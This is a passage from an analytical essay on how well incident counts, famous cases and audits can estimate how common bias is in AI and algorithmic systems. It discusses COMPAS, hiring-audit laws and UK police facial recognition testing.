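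The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is more cautious about trends than Mengesha and colleagues. It warns users of its new database that reports alone cannot establish rates, track how they change or compare products, according to the Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*. In its *Drug Adverse Event Overview*, the FDA says that totals are likely rising because of better reporting, and that common drugs may have more reports because more people take them.

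AI reporting will probably change too. Atherton's search raised the number of Kosovo records within three months. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted press coverage into 14 themes and found that some were gaining attention while others were losing it. New laws could have a similar effect to the EU drug rule, although the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents only to the authorities, who do not have to publish them.

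These problems affect Mengesha and colleagues' method less than they affect a simple chart of incidents, because their estimates rely mainly on other sources. The German results suggest that analysts who use incident counts should stick to serious, clearly defined harms. For bias, a wrongful arrest might qualify, since it leaves police and court records, but a slightly lower score on a job application would not.

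### How much goes unreported?

Drug researchers can also estimate how many side effects are missing from the reports. They monitor a group of patients closely, record every reaction they find and check how many were reported to the official system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 such studies. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported.

The middle half of the under-reporting estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. At 82%, 100 reports would represent about 560 reactions, and at 98%, 5,000. This range would make it hard to convert reports into a reliable total, even in a field with dozens of studies. Even severe reactions can go unreported. Of 674 Canadian cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, only 4% reached the national programme, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

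The 94% figure may be out of date for drugs, as Dubrall and colleagues note, and it can't be applied to AI. Under-reporting of AI bias could well be worse, because patients usually know that they took a drug and their doctors know how to report a reaction, whereas Anna does not know that a model scored her. There seems to be no comparable estimate for AI bias, but researchers could make one by auditing a random sample of systems and checking how many of the biased ones were already in an incident database.

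### What the counts do support

Confirmed cases give a lower bound on harm, because the true number cannot be smaller than the number found. This is useful when someone claims that a kind of bias never happens, or when a regulator needs grounds to investigate. If the exposure is known, the cases also give a minimum rate. In the invented example, they show that at least 0.5% of systems in sector A and at least 1% in sector B are biased, but the actual rates are 5% and 50%.

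The raw number of database entries is not a safe lower bound, because some entries are duplicates or do not describe a specific harm. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* for chatbot self-harm cases from 2025, they found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three cases remained, with four people harmed. In December 2026 the monitor listed the same fall in the price of Bitcoin twice. Investors feared that AI would be used to break the currency's encryption, but nobody had yet done so. Some allegations also turn out to be unfounded or remain unproven, as the Apple Card investigation showed.

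An analyst who can set limits on the share of biased systems that people report can also calculate an upper bound. If that share is between 2% and 10%, the 50 cases in sector A imply between 500 and 2,500 biased systems, or 5% to 25% of the total. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) describes a formal method of this kind, in which the range widens as the share of unreported incidents grows. It recommends getting audit data directly from organizations that use AI, since public databases lack the denominators needed to calculate a rate.

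## How far do well-known cases represent their sectors?

Writers on AI bias often use one well-known case to illustrate a whole sector. Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026), in *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*, survey documented harm "across a range of sectors". They use Amazon's recruiting tool as their example from employment and COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, as their example from criminal justice. Malone-Gawu is more cautious and calls the sectors in the dissertation "illustrative backdrops".

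One case can show how a bias arises and can disprove a general claim. To use it to estimate how common bias is in the sector, a researcher also has to know how it compares with lesser-known systems.

### Typical, extreme and influential cases

Political scientists have a similar problem, because they often study a few countries to learn about many. *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* (Seawright and Gerring, 2008) sorts cases by how they relate to the others. Its main example is the link between wealth and democracy in 1995, when richer countries were usually more democratic.

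A *typical* case fits the general pattern. In 26 countries, the democracy score was within one point of what the country's wealth predicted. An *extreme* case lies far from the average:

extremeness = distance from the average ÷ standard deviation

On a scale from −10 to 10, the average democracy score was 2.76, with a standard deviation of 6.92. Qatar and Saudi Arabia were the most extreme cases. Both scored −10, which is 1.84 standard deviations below the average. A case is *influential* if leaving it out would noticeably change the overall result. Nepal was the most influential by a wide margin.

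Typical cases help researchers understand how a known relationship works, and extreme cases help them look for causes nobody has thought of. But Seawright and Gerring could classify countries as typical or extreme only because they had figures for all of them. Nobody has a list of hiring tools with a measure of bias for each, so we can't tell whether Amazon's tool was typical or extreme. The worst harms are the most likely to make the news, so the well-known cases are probably more extreme than average, at least in their consequences.

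A handful of cases chosen at random could still misrepresent a sector. When Seawright and Gerring simulated random samples from a population with an average of 0.5, the sample averages had a standard deviation of 0.128 for samples of five, compared with about 0.009 for samples of 1,000. If 20% of hiring tools were biased, five tools chosen at random would include no biased ones about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). *A Careful Look at Modern Case Selection Methods* used simulations to compare nine ways of choosing cases to estimate causal effects. Random selection generally did well, as did choosing influential cases or a deliberately diverse set.

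### When one case is enough

Choosing only cases where the outcome occurred can produce false explanations. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, looked at research on the fast-growing economies of Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled workers and unions, so scholars concluded that this labour repression had helped the economies grow. Geddes rated labour repression in a much larger set of developing countries and found it just as often in the slow-growing ones. It explained only 7% of the variation in growth (R² = 0.07).

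Among East Asian countries alone, R² was 0.56, which would have seemed to confirm the theory. A researcher might choose those countries for their location, but growth was unusually high across the region, so this has much the same effect as choosing them for their growth. Studying only AI systems that led to lawsuits creates a similar problem, because biased systems are presumably more likely to end up in court.

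In *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, Flyvbjerg (2006) rejects the textbook view that nobody can generalize from a single case. One example is a clinic that wanted to know whether working with organic solvents causes brain damage. The clinic looked for a company that followed all the safety rules instead of sampling local companies. If workers had brain damage even there, workers at less careful companies probably did too. Flyvbjerg calls such an example a *critical case*.

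A single case can also disprove a claim that something never happens. The hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, yet its scores were racially biased. This refutes the claim that a system can't be racially biased without data on race.

Critical cases are hard to identify in advance. Flyvbjerg chose the Danish city of Aalborg as a critical case because rational urban planning seemed stronger there than anywhere else in Denmark. If planners lost out to powerful interests in Aalborg, they would probably lose everywhere. Halfway through the research, Flyvbjerg found that the local business lobby was also unusually strong. Aalborg was therefore an extreme case, and planners might do better in cities with weaker lobbies.

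The hospital study supports the general claim that an algorithm will probably underestimate Black patients' needs if it uses cost to represent medical need and the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White ones. A developer elsewhere can check whether both conditions hold. To estimate how common this bias is, somebody would have to count how many health systems meet both conditions.

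Flyvbjerg argues that understanding a problem's causes is often more important than knowing how frequently it occurs. That may be true for a developer who wants to avoid a bias, but a regulator with ten auditors also needs to know where bias is common.

### COMPAS in one Florida county

COMPAS, sold by Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica tested these scores in Broward County, Florida, where officials used them mainly to decide whether to release people before trial.

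According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the journalists obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched names and birth dates to court records to see who had been arrested again within two years. They had enough follow-up information to compare errors for 7,214 people. They counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk".

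| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of people with a new arrest who had a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Share of people with a higher score who had a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

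Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher COMPAS score. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were more likely to have a low score. Northpointe replied that COMPAS was fair because similar proportions of Black and white defendants with high-risk labels went on to reoffend. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both sides were right. As with Amsterdam's welfare model, the measures conflict because the predicted outcome, in this case a new arrest, is more common in one group than in the other.

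In ProPublica's data, most of the gap between the false positive rates for Black and white defendants follows from the difference in their arrest rates. COMPAS gave a higher score to 72% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest, and 63% of its higher scores for Black defendants were correct. If both figures had been the same for white defendants, COMPAS would have correctly flagged about 696 of the 966 with a new arrest and wrongly flagged about 409 of the 1,488 without one. The false positive rate for white defendants would then have been about 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants.

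That does not settle whether the gap is fair, because an arrest is an imperfect sign of a crime. *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a systematic review, criticises debates about racial bias for often mixing up whether Black defendants get higher scores, whether they have higher recorded crime rates (perhaps because of unfair policing), and whether their scores are too high for their actual behaviour. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the figures in the table are not enough to answer the last question.

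### How firm are the COMPAS numbers?

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a reanalysis by other researchers, reports that the two-year Broward dataset included too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The table therefore overstates the share of higher-risk scores that were correct. The false positive rate hardly changes, because it depends only on people who did not reoffend.

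ProPublica also compared defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and later behaviour. Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white ones to get a higher score. Some of that gap could come from information missing from the comparison. Northpointe told ProPublica that its formula includes education and employment, but kept the exact calculations secret, so outsiders could not work out what caused the gap.

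A decade later, *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) applied newer statistical methods to the COMPAS dataset. It estimated that Black people's scores were 12% to 19% higher than those of otherwise similar people, and Hispanic people's 5% to 9% higher. In ProPublica's model, by contrast, Hispanic defendants' odds of a higher score were about 35% lower than those of comparable white defendants. The result for Black defendants has been consistent across different methods, while the result for Hispanic defendants seems to depend on the method.

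The size of the bias also depends on the cut-off. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to be wrongly labelled, instead of nearly twice as likely. A county that detains only people with high scores could therefore have a larger relative gap than one that also detains people with medium scores, even if both use the same software on the same defendants.

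ProPublica chose COMPAS because it was one of the most popular tools in the country. It chose Broward County because the county was large, used the tool before trial and was in a state with strong open-records laws. The county was chosen for practical reasons, so it may not be typical. But the journalists did not choose it for a known bias, which makes the case better evidence about the sector than a scandal that came to light through complaints.

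The result still affected how famous the case became. ProPublica mentions research from the same year on about 34,000 federal offenders and a different risk tool. Black offenders had higher average scores, but the researchers concluded that the difference was not due to bias. They used a standard close to Northpointe's, asking whether a given score meant the same risk of arrest for both groups. That study covered more people than the Broward data, but few people outside the field have heard of it.

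### Other risk tools and other places

There was little evidence on other tools when ProPublica did its work. In 2013 Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh reviewed 19 risk tools used in the United States and found that most had been tested in only one or two US studies, often by the people who developed them. Desmarais told ProPublica that there was no substantial set of US studies on whether the scores were racially biased.

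The few results that did exist varied. In a 2006 study of 532 men in a work-release programme, Kevin Whiteacre found that the Level of Service Inventory-Revised incorrectly classified 42.7% of African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7% of white men and 25% of Hispanic men. Canadian researchers later found that racial differences in scores from the same family of tools were more consistent in the United States than in Canada. The Broward pattern is therefore not unique to COMPAS, but the size of the disparity probably depends on the place as well as the tool.

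More recent research has looked at what happens after courts adopt these tools. UMass Chan Medical School's *Bringing Data to the Debate on Risk Assessments* (2024) summarizes a systematic review of 21 articles on 13 tools. The reviewers looked for changes in racial disparities in decisions such as detention, bond and sentencing.

| Effect on racial or ethnic disparities | Articles |
|---|---|
| No effect | 10 |
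| Decrease | 8 |
| Possible increase | 3 |

In one of the three articles that found a possible increase, white people on probation received longer sentences than Black people after the tool was introduced. Only two of the 21 articles therefore suggest that a tool made disparities worse for people of colour.

This does not contradict ProPublica, which measured bias in scores, not in decisions. A biased score can still reduce disparities if judges were more biased without it, and it may have no effect if they ignore it. But the review casts doubt on Karthikeyan and Boudourides' claim that COMPAS's errors "translate into longer sentences, harsher bail conditions". ProPublica's error rates show which defendants got which scores, but not how long their sentences were.

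The review also does not show that 38% of risk tools reduce disparities, because several articles can cover the same tool and the 13 tools were not a random sample of the dozens in use. Most of the studies looked at brief screening before trial, and about half compared only Black and white people. Only five of the 18 articles that found no effect or a decrease had strong methods, as did one of the three other articles. Weak studies can easily miss a real effect, so some findings of "no effect" may mean that the researchers could not tell. The review is still a better guide to the sector than Broward alone, since it covers many places and includes tools that nobody had accused of bias.

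### Are biased health-care algorithms the exception?

Unlike with COMPAS, the manufacturer of the hospital algorithm confirmed the bias in its own national data. That confirmation extends the finding to other users of the product, but not to clinical algorithms in general.

Tipton and colleagues' review for the US government looked at a wider range of algorithms, many of them simple formulas rather than AI, and found that some increased racial disparities while others reduced them. A widely used formula for kidney function adjusted for race in a way that made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier, which could delay their access to a transplant. Revised US rules for allocating donated kidneys reduced racial disparities. They counted waiting time from the start of dialysis, which helped people whose doctors had been slow to put them on the list.

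Anyone who knew only the famous hospital case would probably not expect an algorithm to reduce disparities. But the review covers only algorithms that researchers had studied, and they may be more likely to study an algorithm if they suspect a problem or if its developers have just tried to fix one. So we can't use the mix of results to estimate what share of clinical algorithms are biased.

### When one vendor serves many employers

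A case is more informative about a sector when many organizations use the same system. Bommasani and colleagues note that by May 2023, more than 60% of the 100 largest US companies by revenue used algorithms from the hiring vendor HireVue. If one of HireVue's models were biased, the bias could affect applicants to many employers at once.

How much we can learn about one pymetrics client from another's results depends on what the two clients share. If they used the same model, evidence of a biased score at one would apply directly to the other. Their impact ratios could still differ, because different people apply to each.

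Most pairs of clients did not share a model, though, and results varied between kinds of job. The share of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants was 3.1% in sales and 16.7% in computing and mathematics. Some employers saw the scores only as "recommend" or "do not recommend", while others saw three or five levels. An employer that interviewed only applicants in the top level would have had a stricter cut-off than the one the researchers analyzed.

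Northpointe also offers a separate version of COMPAS for women, which Broward County did not use. Among people with high-risk scores there, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years, so a high score overstated women's risk relative to men's. A county that uses the women's version might not have this problem.

In *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026) warn against matching cases by vendor or tool name. A popular model accumulates incidents from many unrelated uses, while different models used for the same purpose can cause the same kind of harm. They suggest comparing systems by intended use instead. Trustible, where Kornilova works, has an AI model write a short statement of purpose for each incident and each system a customer uses, then looks for similar pairs.

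Matching a system to past incidents is a sensible way to find relevant warnings, but a company cannot use it to estimate how likely the harm is. Only some of pymetrics' models showed adverse impact, although all had the same purpose. Kornilova and colleagues also point out that a system with no matching incident may still be risky.

### Laws that could cover a whole sector

Researchers would not have to rely on famous cases if every organization had to test its systems and publish the results. New York City's Local Law 144 comes close for hiring because it requires employers to publish a summary of each yearly audit. In principle, anyone could collect the summaries and calculate how often tools have low impact ratios.

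In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because some may not use automated tools. Employers also have considerable discretion to decide whether the law applies to them, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a missing report is a violation. The researchers call this situation "null compliance".

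City inspections have not filled the gap. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

Published audits may understate how many tools have low impact ratios, because an employer whose tool has a low ratio has more reason to decide that the law does not apply. Suppose 100 employers each use one covered tool, and 30 of the tools have a ratio below 0.8. If only three of those 30 employers publish their audits, while 35 of the other 70 do, then 8% of the 38 published audits show a low ratio, compared with 30% of all the tools.

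Even with full compliance, an audit could combine data from several employers. The city's guidance lets vendors give auditors such data, and its example calculation appears to merge all of it. Bommasani and colleagues point out that this blurs the differences between jobs and even between employers. Pymetrics could therefore pass its 2023 audit even though many individual positions had large gaps. A complete collection of such audits would show how common low ratios are among tools, but not among employers or jobs.

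Public registers of government algorithms can give researchers a list from which to draw a random sample. Seawright and Gerring's methods require such a list, and news reports cannot provide one. But a register does not establish whether the systems on it are biased. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check, for example, gave a favourable account of the model's fairness before new biases appeared in the pilot. Registers also leave out private employers, and agencies may forget or decline to list a system.

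The EU's AI Act will go further by placing duties on companies as well as public bodies. It treats AI for hiring as high-risk, and developers of high-risk systems will have to collect and analyze data on how those systems perform in use. These duties were due to apply in August 2026. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a change to the law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

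Even then, researchers may not get comparable figures. Mengesha and colleagues note that the Act does not specify how companies should analyze their monitoring data. Two vendors could both comply even if one calculated impact ratios for each job and the other pooled the jobs. New laws in California and New York will not help with bias in hiring or welfare, because their incident-reporting rules cover only a few developers of the most advanced AI, and only incidents involving catastrophic harm, security breaches or loss of control.

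### Which systems get audited?

Auditors measure bias systematically, but their audits are not necessarily more representative than news stories. Auditors can only examine what they can access, and few of the systems in the best-known audits came from anything like a random sample.

| System or data | Why outsiders could examine it | What similar audits would miss |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | The dataset is public | Training data that companies keep secret |
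| COMPAS in Broward County | Florida has strong open-records laws | Tools in places with weaker laws |
| pymetrics | The vendor shared its records voluntarily | Vendors that refuse |
| Hospital algorithm | A hospital held scores and medical records | Organizations that do not record what happens to people |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | The city agreed to run journalists' code | Agencies that refuse |

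Studying only the systems that outsiders can access could make bias look either more or less common than it is. A vendor that expects good results has more reason to open its records, so audits of volunteers may understate bias. Records laws have a less predictable effect. They allow scrutiny of public agencies that would never have volunteered, but journalists usually request records from agencies they already suspect.

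Pymetrics could be a critical case in Flyvbjerg's sense. The company tried to remove bias from each model before using it and let independent researchers examine its records. If racial gaps appeared even there, one might expect them to be at least as common at vendors that take fewer precautions, just as the clinic in his example expected more brain damage at less careful workplaces.

The argument is reasonable for vendors with similar products, but Flyvbjerg's experience in Aalborg is a reason for caution. Pymetrics may have been unusually careful but also unusually exposed to bias, for example if scores from games differ more between racial groups than scores from résumés do. Bommasani and colleagues know of no way to get comparable data from other vendors, so nobody can yet check whether pymetrics was a favourable case.

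Amsterdam is a safer example because it tests the narrower claim that careful testing before launch guarantees equal treatment. The city tested for bias and corrected it before the pilot, yet the pilot still showed gaps between groups. This one case refutes the claim even if Amsterdam is unusual, but it does not show how often such gaps remain in cities that test carefully.

Bommasani and colleagues worry that publishing their audit will discourage other vendors from sharing data or recording applicants' race. Future audits would then cover an even narrower group of companies. They suggest that legislators consider requiring hiring vendors to give researchers access, as the EU's Digital Services Act requires of online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU. Researchers could then choose which vendors to study rather than rely on volunteers.

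## What happens when both methods examine the same system?

British police look for suspects by comparing photographs with about 19 million pictures of people in custody. In 2025 an audit found that the software behind these searches makes more mistakes about some groups than others, but at that point nobody could name a person the bias had harmed. In the Apple Card case, customers first publicly accused the credit card of sex discrimination, and a regulator then examined the bank's data and found nothing unlawful.

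### How a laboratory tested police face searches

To identify someone in an image, such as a still from a security camera, police run it against the Police National Database. The software scores each stored photograph for similarity and returns the best matches as *candidates*. If police set a threshold, the software leaves out any photograph that scores below it. A higher threshold keeps more innocent people off the list but also excludes more correct matches.

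Forces make about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). A trained operator is supposed to compare the faces, and an investigating officer then has to look for other evidence before acting on a match.

The Home Office commissioned a test of the software, which is made by Cognitec, and the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, including custody-style portraits, selfies, and pictures from phones and cameras. In place of the national database, it used about 180,000 real custody photographs, split equally between Asian, Black and white women and men.

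The laboratory ran 3,513 searches with a portrait of the volunteer in the database. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of them. The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches without the volunteer's portrait. Any candidate returned in these searches was the wrong person, so the false positive rate is the share of these searches that returned a candidate above the threshold.

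| Threshold | Right person found | False positive rate, everyone | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

The size of the bias depends on the threshold and on whether the rates are compared as a ratio or a difference. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for Black women was about 100 times the rate for white women, and the gap was 10 percentage points. At 0.70, the rate was about five times as high, but the gap was 57 percentage points.

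The laboratory tested whether the differences between groups were statistically significant, using a setting of 0.80 for false positives and 0.90 for missed matches. At 0.80, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The next table converts the results into expected errors per 10,000 searches.

| Group | Wrong candidate returned, threshold 0.80 | Wrong candidate returned, threshold 0.90 | Right person missed, threshold 0.90 |
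|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4 | 0 | 870 |
| Asian | 400 | 0 | 210 |
| Black | 550 | 0 | 1,310 |
| Black men | 40 | 0 | 1,700 |
| Black women | 990 | 0 | 990 |

The first two columns of numbers are for searches where the person is not in the database, and the last is for searches where they are. The combined figure for Black people does not show the large difference between the false positive rates for Black men (0.4%) and Black women (9.9%).

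A false positive directly affects someone whose similar-looking custody picture is wrongly matched to the police's photograph, because that person may become a suspect. They usually have the same ethnicity and sex as the person police are looking for, so innocent Black women in the database bear most of the risk from searches for Black women.

### How firm are these numbers?

Chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap between white people and the other two groups. But the widely quoted ratio of 100 to 1 is imprecise, because the rate for white people depends on very few errors. That rate's standard error is as large as the rate itself, which happens when a single volunteer accounts for all the errors in a group. If two more white volunteers had each had a similar error, the rate for Asian people would have been about 33 times the white rate. The rate for Black women is also uncertain,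 with a rough 95% range of 5% to 15%, because the test included only 60 of them.

The figures also come from unusually good photographs. The laboratory required each one to be in focus and show the whole face, while police often have only a blurred or partial image.

The real database is about 100 times as large as the one in the test, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. It also has a different mix of people. If its photographs follow the arrest figures in the laboratory's report, it has about six times as many pictures of Black women as the test database and more than 80 times as many of white women. At the same threshold, false positives should therefore be more common for both groups than in the test, but the ratio between the two groups' rates should be smaller.

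The test results rule out one possible cause of the bias but do not explain it. All six groups in the test database were the same size, so Black women could not have had more false matches because the database contained more of them. The makeup of the database could still explain the difference by age. Volunteers over 41 had a false positive rate of only 0.1%, and fewer than a quarter of the custody photographs showed people that old. Tracing the racial gap further would probably require access to Cognitec's model and training data.

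The Home Office and police leaders have refused to say which threshold police use, but the Home Office has said that the software found the right person in over 99% of the test searches at the police's setting. That fits a threshold of about 0.80 or lower and rules out 0.85, where the figure was 97.4%. The "limited set of circumstances" in which the Home Office says the bias occurs probably includes the setting that police were using.

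### No known victims at first

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%.

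Nobody has published how many of the lost leads were correct, so outsiders cannot tell whether the forces' complaint was justified. On the laboratory's clear photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 would lose only about 7% of true matches, which suggests that many of the lost leads were wrong. But a true match is more likely to score below the threshold when the image is poor, so police may have lost many correct leads as well.

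The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, did not hear about the bias until late November 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs did, and the public found out in early December. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it "disappointing" that the office had not heard sooner, given its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

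The APCC (2025), which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, responded that there was no evidence of adverse impact in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design". Wilding and Boffey note that police forces had also not reported any wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025.

Anyone relying on documented cases would therefore have had no reason to suspect the software, even after more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024. But the lack of cases is weak evidence that nobody was harmed. People whom police question because of a false match may never learn that software suggested them, and nobody knows how many people this has happened to. Reports of wrongful arrests would also have had to come from the forces that made the arrests.

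### Later allegations and the replacement software

In February 2026 the Guardian reported that police had arrested an Asian man for a burglary 100 miles away because of a facial recognition error. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a letter to the Home Secretary, cites this story and mentions allegations that other men from ethnic minorities were wrongfully arrested. At least one of the alleged wrongful arrests took place after the laboratory's report.

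These allegations make it much harder to argue that the errors are harmless, but they do not confirm the laboratory's results. The letter does not identify the software behind each match, and British police use products from several companies. The Asian man's case is consistent with the test results, in which Asian men had a false positive rate of 5.3% at a threshold of 0.80. But a poor photograph could have caused the same mistake with unbiased software.

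The committee asked the Home Secretary how many people police had arrested after a mistaken identification and how the Home Office tracks such cases. In November 2026 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, published findings that suggest any count would be incomplete. Police do not always record their face searches, so someone can become a suspect without a record of why, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software.

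Police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them (about 215,000) returned at least one possible match. The figures do not show how often the possible matches included the right person.

Police have better figures for live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by for people on a watchlist. Officers can check an alert on the spot, so they usually find out whether it was right. Of 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's cameras in 2024–25, ten were false, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. That is about 0.5% of alerts but 0.0003% of the faces scanned. Nobody can calculate an equivalent of the 0.5% figure for the national database without following up each search.

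The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. Some of its settings show no significant difference between demographic groups, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a separate laboratory test. The old software also had such settings, at least for false positives, so this result is only partly reassuring. At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory found that the differences were not significant, and at 0.90 it found no false positives. The police raised the threshold in 2024 but then returned to the earlier one.

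In March 2026 the committee understood from a minister's letter that forces outside a pilot were still using the old algorithm. The committee asked whether police would have to keep the new algorithm at settings without significant bias. It is unclear whether forces nationwide have since switched to it. The government now plans a law on police facial recognition and an independent body with powers to enforce standards, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

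### What wrongful arrests show that error rates cannot

The laboratory did not test how well officers check the candidates. Suppose police run 10,000 searches for Black women who are not in the database, and the software returns a wrong candidate in 990 of them. If officers mistakenly accept one in 100 of these candidates, about ten innocent people come under investigation. If they accept one in five, 198 do, even though the algorithm's false positive rate is the same.

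Wrongful arrests can show how this checking fails. In 2023 police in Detroit arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a face search returned an old photograph of her and the victim picked it out of a line-up. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and the suspect apparently was not pregnant.

The line-up did not independently confirm the software's match. The software searches for faces that resemble the suspect's, so an innocent person it selects is also someone a witness could easily mistake for the suspect. An auditor who measured only the software's error rate would not discover this problem. Evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, such as phone records or an alibi, is a much better check on a match.

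The inspectorate found a related problem in Britain, where some officers placed "excessive reliance" on possible matches without doing enough other checks. This finding weakens the Home Office's main defence of the old software, which was that trained people review every match, but it does not show how often the checks fail.

Cases also show harm to individuals. Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime in London, is suing the Metropolitan Police after its live facial recognition cameras wrongly identified him. He says police held him for 30 minutes while he proved his identity. They did not arrest him, so a count of wrongful arrests would leave out this kind of harm.

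But a wrongful arrest on its own is weak evidence of bias, because even software that treats every group equally will sometimes match the wrong person. It also seldom shows why the software failed. The OECD's *Pregnant Woman Wrongfully Arrested After Faulty Facial Recognition Match in Detroit* (2023) attributes the failure to biased training data. That is possible, but an arrest and the press coverage of it cannot establish what was in the training data.

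### Why the Apple Card complaints did not hold up

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Other customers made similar complaints, but in 2021 New York's financial regulator cleared Apple and the issuing bank, Goldman Sachs, of unlawful discrimination.

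The complaints were reasonable grounds for an investigation but poor evidence of bias. Two people who share an income can have different debts, missed payments and credit histories. People with surprising credit limits were also more likely to post about them than couples with similar limits.

To look for a wider pattern, the regulator analyzed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, using regression to compare men and women with similar finances. A sample this large would probably have revealed even a small average difference between them. The analysis is therefore good evidence that the bank did not generally treat women worse than men with the same credit characteristics.

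A regression that controls for characteristics such as credit history cannot rule out bias that enters through those characteristics. Suppose a bank gives a $10,000 limit to everyone with a long credit history and $4,000 to everyone else. If 80% of men and 60% of women have long histories, the average limit is $8,800 for men and $7,600 for women. A regression that controls for credit history would show no difference between the sexes. Analysts who rely on that result are treating a shorter history as a legitimate reason for a lower limit, even though women might have shorter histories because the family's accounts were in their husbands' names.

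A finding of "no unlawful discrimination" is therefore narrower than a finding of "no bias", if bias means any systematic difference between groups. The analysis covered only applicants from one state in the card's early months, so it does not show how the bank treated people elsewhere or later.

People could also detect the card's problem much more easily than the police software's. A married couple can compare credit limits at home, but someone whose custody photograph appears in a list of candidates cannot see the list. This helps explain why the card attracted many complaints and the police software almost none, although the evidence of bias is much stronger for the software.

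### When an audit becomes an incident

The laboratory's test is itself a documented case, *Incident 1305* in the AI Incident Database. The entry describes the higher false positive rates for Black and Asian people and links to four press articles, all about the laboratory's findings or the police's response to them. It lists groups such as "Black people in the United Kingdom" as harmed, but no individual victims. It lists the developers as "unknown", although Cognitec's name is on the cover of the laboratory's report.

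The record is dated 5 December 2025, around the time the findings became public. A plot of incidents by date would show the problem with the police software appearing that month, although police chiefs had known about it since September 2024 and the current version of the algorithm dates from 2021.

The 2018 test of emotion-reading software on photographs of basketball players is another example. *Incident 454* in the AI Incident Database lists two reports: the study itself and the researcher's own article about it in The Conversation, *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*. The test used 400 player photographs from a single season. *Gender Shades* also appears in this literature as both an audit and a famous case.

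Recording audits in an incident database helps people who want warnings about a product, but it can mislead anyone who treats the database as separate confirmation of the audit. If two independent tests each have a one in 20 chance of finding a bias that doesn't exist, the chance that both make this error is one in 400. If the second source is a news story about the first test, the chance is still one in 20.

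The laboratory's finding also appears elsewhere. The parliamentary committee's letter includes the laboratory's result that false positives are 100 times more likely for Asian faces than for white ones at certain settings. The inspectorate also concluded that the algorithm is more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, but this may well be the same result, because the Home Office requested the inspection in response to the laboratory's report.

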